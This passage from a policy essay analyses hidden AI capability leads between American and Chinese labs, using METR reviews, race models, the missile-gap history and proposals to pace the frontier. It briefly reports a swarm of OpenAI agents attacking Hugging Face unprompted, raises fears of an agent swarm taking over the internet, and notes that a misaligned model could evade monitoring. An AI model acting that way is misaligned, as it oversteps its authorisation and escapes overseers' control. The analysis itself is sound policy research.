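Anthropic's public statements were also less alarming than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July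 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the published figure to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra assumes that models improve through more computing power and better methods. If overall progress is twice as fast as before and computing power is growing no faster, methods must be improving two to three times as fast.

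Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these are about equally important, the speed of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

so with the same computing power, a speed-up of two to three requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because the easiest ideas run out first.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match is less impressive than it looks, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's answer depends heavily on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. Squaring METR's figure of two also magnifies any error in it.

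Another METR document gives a firmer date. On 9 November, METR (2026) published observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made by 23 September, before the model's release. METR believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic and METR therefore knew of this improvement at least 47 days before METR told the public. Anthropic must have known for longer, since it had to train the model before anyone could test it.

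### Adding hidden months to the visible lead

Suppose that released American models are 8 months ahead of released Chinese ones, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4. If American laboratories' best models are x months ahead of their own releases, and Chinese laboratories' best models are y months ahead of theirs, the real lead in months is

8 + x − y

The real lead is 11 months if x is 4 and y is 1, but only 4 months if x is 2 and y is 6. These values are illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of x or y.

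If American laboratories are x months ahead of their releases and Chinese laboratories are y months ahead of theirs, a comparison of released models is wrong by the difference between x and y. If both were four months ahead, the comparison would be right. With a visible American lead of 8 months, China would be ahead only if y exceeded x by more than 8, which seems unlikely. A shorter visible lead would be easier to overturn. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months (93 days) behind on 3 December. With that gap, an x of 2 and a y of 6 would put China about a month ahead.

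The evidence from Anthropic suggests that x is at least a month or two, and four months is plausible. x falls when a company releases its best model and grows as the company trains the next. There is almost no evidence about y, but it is probably smaller than x because Chinese developers are short of chips and attract users by releasing models quickly. However, some of them have begun to keep their best models proprietary, which makes it easier to delay a release without anyone noticing.

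The hidden part of the American lead may grow. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company build the next one, such as making safety filters, dealing with lawyers and training the model to design slides. Patel, who wants to require companies to release a model before using it to build a successor, expects them to become less willing to do this work as the race speeds up.

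A lead in months also doesn't show how much more the leader can do. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If unreleased models follow the same trend, a four-month head start multiplies the length of task by

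2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2

which would turn 27 hours into about 58.

In 2025, when METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months, a four-month head start would have multiplied the length of task a model could complete by only 1.5. So even if companies hold models back no longer than before, the gap between what they have and what the public can use is growing.

These tasks are mostly in software, and models do worse when success is harder to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. A model that can handle tasks 2.2 times as long is therefore not necessarily 2.2 times as valuable to a company or an army.

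Companies also have an advantage with models they have already released. Kwon and Casper note that employees may use versions with fewer safeguards and give those versions access to internal code and training systems. Companies can also run far more copies. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That figure is very loose, but it means x can be above zero even on the day a company releases its best model.

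### Chips, buildings and electricity

Training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment, which is harder to hide than the model. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, and the largest buyers report their capital spending. These figures help set an upper limit on the computing power a company could use for training. But they don't separate training from other uses, and they miss chips that a company rents or obtains through smuggling.

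In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The researchers had to extrapolate from reported cases and other evidence about the trade. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling was substantial, but the upper end of the range is more than twenty times the lower end, which makes it a poor basis for calculating what Chinese laboratories could train.

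Looking for the electricity these chips use may not narrow the range. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the median estimate of 140,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts. Satellites could easily see a single data centre that large, but smugglers' customers could spread the chips across dozens of ordinary buildings. A total of 10,000 chips would need only 14 megawatts and would be harder still to spot.

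Satellite photographs are more useful for big, concentrated sites. Analysts can count the cooling units outside a data centre and estimate how much heat they remove, which is close to the power the computers can use. Epoch AI combines this method with building permits and companies' statements. The photographs show when construction starts and roughly how large the site will be, but not whether the chips have arrived or what the company is using them for.

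Local power supplies can reveal more than a company has announced. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. Thermal images later showed heat coming from 33 of them. This was good evidence that xAI was using a lot of power, but not of how well its next model would perform, because a company with a better training method might get the same result with half the electricity.

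### Hiring, refrigerators and missing papers

Job advertisements can indicate what a laboratory plans to work on before it publishes anything. If an AI company suddenly hired many cryptographers, for example, it might have found a way to attack encryption, or it might just want to protect its own systems. Start-ups have another reason to advertise specialist jobs, since a long list of vacancies makes them look successful to investors.

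For quantum computing, outsiders can watch orders for dilution refrigerators, which cool superconducting qubits to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Only a few companies, such as Bluefors in Finland, make large ones. A big order suggests that a laboratory plans to build a bigger superconducting machine, but physicists also use these refrigerators for other experiments. Machines based on trapped ions or neutral atoms don't need them. Chinese companies now make their own, so foreign suppliers' sales figures miss part of the Chinese market.

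Researchers can also reveal secret work by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked in foreign journals for responses to his work on fission and noticed that American physicists had almost stopped writing about the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right, but reports from spies in Britain probably influenced Soviet leaders more than his letter did.

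The silence about fission was informative because it had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics and many groups stopped publishing at about the same time. A gradual decline is harder to interpret. American AI companies have been publishing less for years because of competition, and researchers also stop writing about ideas that fail, so the absence of a paper on some training method doesn't mean the method works.

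A gap in publications also takes time to show. Reuters' sources said that Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November 2026. Papers often appear months after the work, so someone who followed only the journals might not have noticed the change until well into 2027.

### Encryption deadlines

Government deadlines for replacing encryption are probably a poor guide to when a quantum computer will break it. Before the December 2026 announcements, NIST planned to disallow today's main public-key methods after 2035. Britain also aimed to complete the change by 2035, while Australia's cyber agency wanted organisations to stop using the old methods by the end of 2030. Britain and Australia share intelligence closely, so the five-year difference probably reflects how cautious each is and how fast each thinks organisations can move, more than any secret knowledge.

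A deadline for replacing encryption also depends on how long information must stay secret, because adversaries may already be recording messages to decrypt later. If information must stay secret for 25 years and replacing the encryption takes 10, a government should start 35 years before anyone has a CRQC. An agency might therefore set a deadline of 2035 even if it didn't expect a CRQC until 2060.

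In August 2015 the NSA surprised cryptographers by announcing plans to move to post-quantum cryptography. It advised organisations that had not yet adopted elliptic-curve methods to save their money and wait. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined theories about why, including a secret advance in quantum computing and a hidden weakness in elliptic curves, but could not establish the NSA's reasons. Eleven years later, nobody has publicly shown that the agency had made such an advance or knew of such a weakness. It may have made the announcement because it realised how long the change would take.

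Outsiders can learn more from a sudden change to a deadline than from the deadline itself. When Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST all brought their timetables forward in December 2026, they had clearly learned something worrying. The immediate cause was weaknesses that researchers had found while testing AI models, but someone who saw only the new dates would probably have guessed that a quantum computer was close.

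### The missile gap

The best-known failure of this kind of inference began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The rocket that carried it was a version of the R-7, a missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies knew from radar and other monitoring that the Soviet Union had tested the R-7 successfully, but they didn't know how many it was building.

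In 1958 a joint intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would first deploy long-range missiles in 1959, could have 100 about a year later, and could have 500 a year or two after that. These totals were what Soviet industry could build if the country's leaders made missiles a priority. Politicians and journalists often repeated them as forecasts of what it would build, and warned of a "missile gap" that would leave the United States exposed.

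By August 1960 the agencies disagreed openly in their joint estimate. For the middle of 1961, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. They had much the same evidence. U-2 spy planes had found no missile bases away from the test ranges, but had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The Air Force could argue that the missiles were in the areas not photographed, and the Army and Navy that a large programme would have left more traces.

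That same month, a capsule from the secret Corona programme returned the first photographs from orbit, which began to settle the question. The mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, after more Corona missions and reports from a Soviet officer spying for the West, the joint estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the number of operational R-7 launchers at about four. Even the Army and Navy's figure had been about twelve times too high, and the United States was well ahead.

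The analysts had correctly judged the capacity of Soviet industry but misjudged how Soviet leaders would use it. The R-7 was enormous, took hours to prepare for launch and needed huge, exposed bases, so the leadership built only a few and waited for a better missile. Outsiders could not have inferred that decision by counting factories or successful tests.

Several people and groups gained from the error. The Air Force was asking for more bombers and missiles, and the companies that built them wanted the contracts. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained as well, by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Spy flights had given President Eisenhower reason to doubt that the gap existed, but he was unwilling to reveal them.

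The same mistake is easy to make with AI and quantum computing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission assumes that China is hiding its best quantum work, when this too is only something China could do. Replacing vulnerable encryption early is worthwhile even if the assumption is wrong, but building something dangerous to catch up is not.

Photographs could correct the missile estimates because launchers were large and countable. Satellites can't do the same for AI models, because a model's weights fit on a few storage drives and a better training method leaves nothing to photograph. An exaggerated estimate of a rival's unreleased models could therefore last much longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

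It also helps to ask what the people making an estimate want. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest figure, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. All of them could have been honest, because people can sincerely prefer the assumptions that suit them when evidence is thin. AI companies that want tighter chip controls, agencies that want larger budgets and employees who want training to stop all have reasons to believe that hidden systems are very powerful. They may be right, but their claims deserve more weight when they come with something outsiders can check, as the Riemann proof did.

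## Does knowing who leads make a race safer or more dangerous?

The missile gap shows that overestimating a rival can lead a country to build weapons it doesn't need. An accurate estimate can also be dangerous if two competitors learn from it that they are nearly level and that either could win by taking fewer precautions. Which danger is greater depends mainly on how far apart the competitors are, how much each minds losing, and how reliably a small lead results in a win.

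### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

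A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, as long as the result is safe. At e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back as long as

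(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e.

When e is 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.4, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3, and would prefer to do so because it values a safer win by the leader at only 0.2. A leader ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.6, and one ahead by 0.5 or more can take every precaution.

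### Three levels of knowledge

In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A large μ means that capability matters much more than corner-cutting, since dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 1 and there are two teams, small gaps are more common than large ones, and the average risk when capabilities are public is

∫ (1 − 2Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ, from Δ = 0 to 0.5

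which comes to 5/12, or about 42%. The general formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives the same answer.

At the other extreme, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it adds ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example, s is exactly 1, so there is no risk, but adding a third team would lower s to 0.67 and raise the risk to 33%.

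In the middle case, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), capped at 1. In the example, this is x/1.5. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages 0.44 and the risk is 56%.

Telling these two teams about each other would therefore lower the risk from 56% to 42%. This does not fit well with the paper's abstract, which says that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams do become more dangerous when they learn their own capabilities, but learning their rivals' can raise or lower the danger, as the body of the paper states and its formulas show.

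| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

With two teams and e at 0.5, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if μ is above 5/3. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. The chance that both are weak falls quickly as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the risk comes from teams that are close in capability, and two strong teams can be as close as two weak ones.

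A team with a capability of 0.9 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.6. It could raise its safety level to 1 if it learned that the rival's capability was 0.3, but would cut it to 0.1 if it learned that the rival's was 0.85. In this model, secrecy therefore makes close races safer and one-sided races more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to reality in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It fits today's leading companies less well, because they test their own models constantly and OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's results before training it. For them the realistic choice is between the last two columns of the table.

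### When the better team can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one of two states has a score higher by d, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−md))

which is the same curve that CAISI uses to relate a model's ability to its chance of solving a task. The number m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time if m is 6, and more than 99% of the time if m is 50.

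When luck matters more, states gain less by cutting corners on safety, so both sides take more care. The change is greatest for rivals that know they are nearly level, because in a decisive race they have the most to gain from a small sacrifice of safety. States that don't know how capable their rivals are adjust more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In their main illustration, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, which of the two is more dangerous switches at an m of 6.

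Secrecy has little safety advantage at those settings, even in a perfectly decisive race. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the risk is about 49% whether knowledge is private or public. Secrecy is much safer only if capability also matters considerably more than corner-cutting, as in the second row of the table.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search for an idea that works. Frontier AI has some of both, since more computing power improves models fairly predictably, but a new method can change who leads.

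Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser as well as the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side alone bears the burden of its own precautions while both share the benefit. This version is probably closer to AI, since a company in second place still trains powerful models and can lose control of them even if it never catches up.

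### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases. They find that secrecy was more dangerous than openness when the gap was large. The United States raced to build missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly thought it was far behind. By contrast, most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind, and have accepted a treaty that gives them access to peaceful nuclear technology if they don't build bombs.

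Two historical cases suggest that public knowledge of who leads is more dangerous when the gap is small. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States rushed its own satellite programme, failing in a launch attempt in December 1957 and succeeding two months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

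These cases show that the model's mechanisms are possible, but four examples chosen to fit a theory can't test it. The missile case also fits less well than it seems to, because ignorance of the gap can't explain the missiles the United States ordered after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead. It had about 40 long-range missiles that year and more than 1,000 by 1965.

The first atomic bomb project also suggests that a leader may not slow down when it learns it has time to spare. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But when Allied investigators found strong evidence in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, the American project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for that reason. By then the project had a huge budget, the United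 States was still at war with Japan, and the Soviet Union was a possible future rival.

### Where the models fit badly

Both models assume one race with one prize. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including the races to use AI in the economy and in national security. They doubt that reaching the frontier first will prove decisive. Anthropic also warned in *2028* that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, competitors have less reason to cut corners, and knowing who leads matters less. The models apply best if one side believes the first to reach some level of AI will gain a lasting advantage, whether or not that belief is true.

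Safety precautions don't always slow AI development. Parrack points out that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and suggests that a steadier pace might have been just as fast. A close rival is no reason to skip precautions that don't slow development. The race models are about precautions that cause delay, such as holding back a finished AI model for months of extra study.

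In these models, teams also learn only their rivals' scores, which doesn't change their own capabilities. In practice, disclosure can narrow the gap between teams because news of an achievement can help others repeat it, as it did after Google announced its code-breaking circuits.

Finally, the models treat disaster as an accident that hurts everyone, including the winner. This describes losing control of an AI system reasonably well, but it fits quantum computing badly. The main danger from a CRQC is that its owner will use it to read other people's messages, and building the machine carefully would not prevent that. Arguments about war and bargaining are more useful for quantum computing.

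### Secret strength as a cause of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when both would be better off agreeing to the likely outcome beforehand. One of his answers was that each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Country A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 50 from a war and B can expect 30, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70. Now suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance to 90%. A now expects 80 from a war, but B doesn't know about the weapon and will concede no more than 70. They fight, although a deal giving A 85 would have left both better off.

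If a country tells a rival about a secret weapon, the rival may not believe it, because it would expect the country to boast whether or not the weapon existed. If the country proved its claim, the rival could prepare a defence. A secret ability to break a rival's codes or disable its power grid presents this problem. In a crisis, a country with such an ability may demand more than its rival thinks reasonable, without being able to explain why.

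Fearon's argument supports more disclosure than *Racing to the Precipice* does, because rivals who know their relative strength can find a bargain more easily. The two are compatible, since Fearon's argument concerns wars over existing disputes and *Racing to the Precipice* concerns accidents during development. The same announcement could therefore make a war less likely and an accident more likely.

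Another of Fearon's explanations is less favourable to disclosure. If one country is about to become much stronger, it can't make a binding promise not to use that strength later, so its rival may prefer to attack now. Better information doesn't solve this problem, and may help the rival decide when to attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a rival's estimate of how soon a weapons programme will be finished predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. Announcing that a country is a year from a decisive AI system could therefore be more dangerous than announcing that it leads.

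### What states choose to reveal

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (*International Security*, winter 2019–20), Brendan Green and Austin Long examine how states decide whether to reveal capabilities that work best while the enemy doesn't know about them. Revealing one can deter a rival or win concessions, but it also invites countermeasures. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability if it has others that could do the same job, and if the rival would find it hard to respond.

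Two cases fit this account. In August 1980 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that were very hard to detect by radar. The Soviet Union could do little to counter them quickly, and the Air Force kept the design of its first stealth fighter secret until 1988. During the Second World War, however, Britain told almost nobody that it was reading messages encrypted with Germany's Enigma machine. Germany could have changed its procedures within weeks, and Britain had no other source as good.

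By the same reasoning, a country should be fairly willing to advertise a strong general AI model, because a rival that hears about it can work harder but has no quick way to make the model useless. The country has more reason to keep a collection of unknown software flaws secret, because a rival can repair them once it knows what they are. The same applies to a method of breaking encryption, since a rival can replace the encryption, though that takes longer.

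If states behave this way, public comparisons of AI models leave out the strengths that matter most in Fearon's argument. Two governments could agree about whose chatbot was better and still badly misjudge each other's ability to attack computer networks.

The encryption findings of December 2026 are a partial exception. The NSA announced that the weaknesses existed, even though this encouraged rivals to replace their encryption. It did so because American systems had the same weaknesses, and the government couldn't get thousands of organisations to hurry without telling them something.

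### Openness about methods and about results

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, returned to the subject in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished several things a developer can be open about, including its source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. When developers share code and findings, more people can use and improve them, and no company can charge monopoly prices for them. Faster progress also benefits people alive today, some of whom would otherwise die before a new treatment arrived.

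The long-term harms of openness come from competition. If everyone can read the leader's code and papers, the leader can't stay far ahead, and a developer with rivals close behind may be unable to use any safety method that causes a delay or makes its system less capable. Under the formula s = Δ/e, with e at 0.5, sharing enough to halve a lead of 0.4 would cut the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.4. But openness also makes it less likely that one company or government will control the technology alone, so someone who fears that outcome more than an accident might accept a closer race.

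Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term. Sharing a safety technique lets followers take precautions more easily, and knowing that a rival has acceptable goals makes losing to it less frightening, which lowers the enmity between teams (e). He was less sure that openness about capabilities was good, because it might tighten the competition.

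A company could publish its safety research and a rough measure of its progress while keeping its training methods secret, though much of the argument about secrecy in AI treats openness as a single quantity. Companies guard their methods most closely, for commercial reasons, so their interests partly coincide with Bostrom's advice. The two diverge when a safety technique also makes a model more useful, because the company then has a reason to keep it secret.

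### How much time can a lead buy?

The size of the lead became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development should slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

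Amodei wants companies to keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that they have time to make each one safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He also says a coordinated slowdown could provide this time while preserving the American lead.

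Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for customers and investors is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that competition when he proposed a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A leader has a commercial interest in a slowdown that keeps everyone in their present order. That interest doesn't show that the proposal is wrong, because only the leader can slow down alone without falling further behind.

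In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei acknowledged that a leading company can do more to draw others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

If the follower keeps its pace, a leader that slows down can gain only as much extra time as its lead before the follower catches up, however gradually it slows. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so the Chinese companies catch up after a year. In that year the American companies make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six extra months for safety work. If they stopped completely, the Chinese companies would catch up after six months, and the American companies would again have gained six months.

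tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, dispute that last condition. They argue that the useful question is what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data. But part comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, researchers returning home, purchased training environments and the use of American models in Chinese research.

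If a third of China's progress came from American models, and that third slowed in step with American companies, a six-month lead would give those companies nine extra months instead of six. If they ran at half speed and also cut off that third, they would stay ahead for three years and gain 18 months. The one-third figure is only illustrative, but the example shows why preventing copying could matter more than a few months' difference in the starting lead.

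Nobody knows how much Chinese AI progress depends on American AI. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' gains to greater efficiency. Some sources of progress, such as smuggled chips, would still help Chinese companies if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation, or training on another model's outputs, because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

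The calculation also assumes that American companies know how far ahead they are. If their lead, including unreleased models, could be anywhere from 2 to 10 months, a cautious government would plan for a 2-month lead. Because of Chinese secrecy, American companies could then lose up to 8 months that they could safely have spent on precautions. A leader in the race model makes the same mistake when it cuts corners because it can't see that its rival is far behind.

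### If safety takes years

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that no realistic American lead is long enough to get the risk very low. Lifland expects that this would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably require an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian governments might build advanced AI first.

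They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, the difference between a 4-month lead and a 10-month lead matters a great deal, and so does whether companies can stop distillation. If it takes many years, either lead is far too short, and a more precise estimate of the lead would change little.

Lifland's modelling also suggests that the measures now under discussion would cause only short delays. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research would continue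 in the meantime. These are middle values from very uncertain forecasts, but if they are roughly right, even a short American lead could be longer than the delays from the proposed measures.

Parrack is more optimistic about a longer slowdown, because he thinks the United States could regain any lead it gave up. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The company could then match its rival's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. This plan also requires less knowledge of secret models, since chips are easier to count. It would fail if reaching some level of AI first brought a permanent advantage.

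Parrack also considers a lead unreliable if China could take it overnight by stealing a model's weights, and he doesn't think American companies are on course to stop a determined state. He would use some of the time gained to improve their security. A poorly protected company might therefore preserve more of the lead by slowing down than it would lose.

### What the follower believes

A follower may assume the worst when a leader is secretive. Governments have acted on such fears before. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos sabotaged a plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear programme. Allied leaders feared the programme might produce a bomb, but it was far behind the American one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten or carry out similar sabotage against any rival that seems close to dominating the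 world with AI.

Clear evidence of a large gap won't necessarily calm a follower either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states use a new technology before learning to control its risks. In this model, a larger gap can increase the danger if the rivals are very hostile, because a follower that expects to lose has less to lose by using the technology early. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits until it has caught up. In the formula s = Δ/e, by contrast, a larger lead always makes the leader safer.

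It is hard to say which description fits China. *2028* quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Anthropic's Mythos Preview by comparing China to a swordsman facing a Gatling gun. A follower might talk that way before taking a gamble, but one analyst's alarm is weak evidence of the government's plans.

Chinese views of an American slowdown also vary. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites experts who see Amodei's proposal and the opposition to it as two ways of containing China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found a more open debate alongside official pushback. People in China's technology and policy circles were mostly sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it, much like their American counterparts. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns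 that hedging one side considers sensible can look like aggression to the other. An American company that slows its releases but keeps training in secret could easily look aggressive to China.

The size of the lead also affects whether the United States and China can reach an agreement. Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety will go best while the United States has a large advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get China to accept a mutual deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares others in return. They find that when the rewards for being first are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too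 large nor too small.

Tighter chip controls, Anthropic's preferred way to widen the lead, could also increase enmity. In the race model, the leader's safety level depends on the lead divided by enmity. If the controls increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader would still choose a safety level of 0.4. Nobody can measure enmity this precisely, but in this model a policy that widens the lead makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

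## What could be disclosed, and to whom?

How much a developer should disclose depends on the audience and the kind of information. A regulator rarely needs to know how a company trained a model, but it needs to know what the company's unreleased models can do. An ally may need to know that an encryption method is weak without needing to know how to break it. The more detail a disclosure contains, and the more people receive it, the more likely it is to help a rival.

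### What the public could learn about unreleased models

Voters and legislators need to know roughly how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones, because the laws they are debating will mostly apply to the next models. Companies and hospitals need to know this to prepare their defences.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose four categories of information about every model they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or maintaining the systems that train new models. This includes models that customers can also buy, since the same model may have far more access inside the company.

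| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on AI research tasks; share of internal computing power they use | Outsiders can see how fast AI is improving inside the company | Reveals strategy and new training runs; may push rivals to speed up | Tell regulators first and the public later; give ratios instead of totals |
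| Usage | Tasks the models do; how long they work unsupervised | Indicates how much damage an accident could do | Reveals working methods; may bring bad publicity | Publish a summary and give auditors the details |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them | Experts can find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the monitoring | Publish how the company trains models to behave, but keep details of the monitors private |
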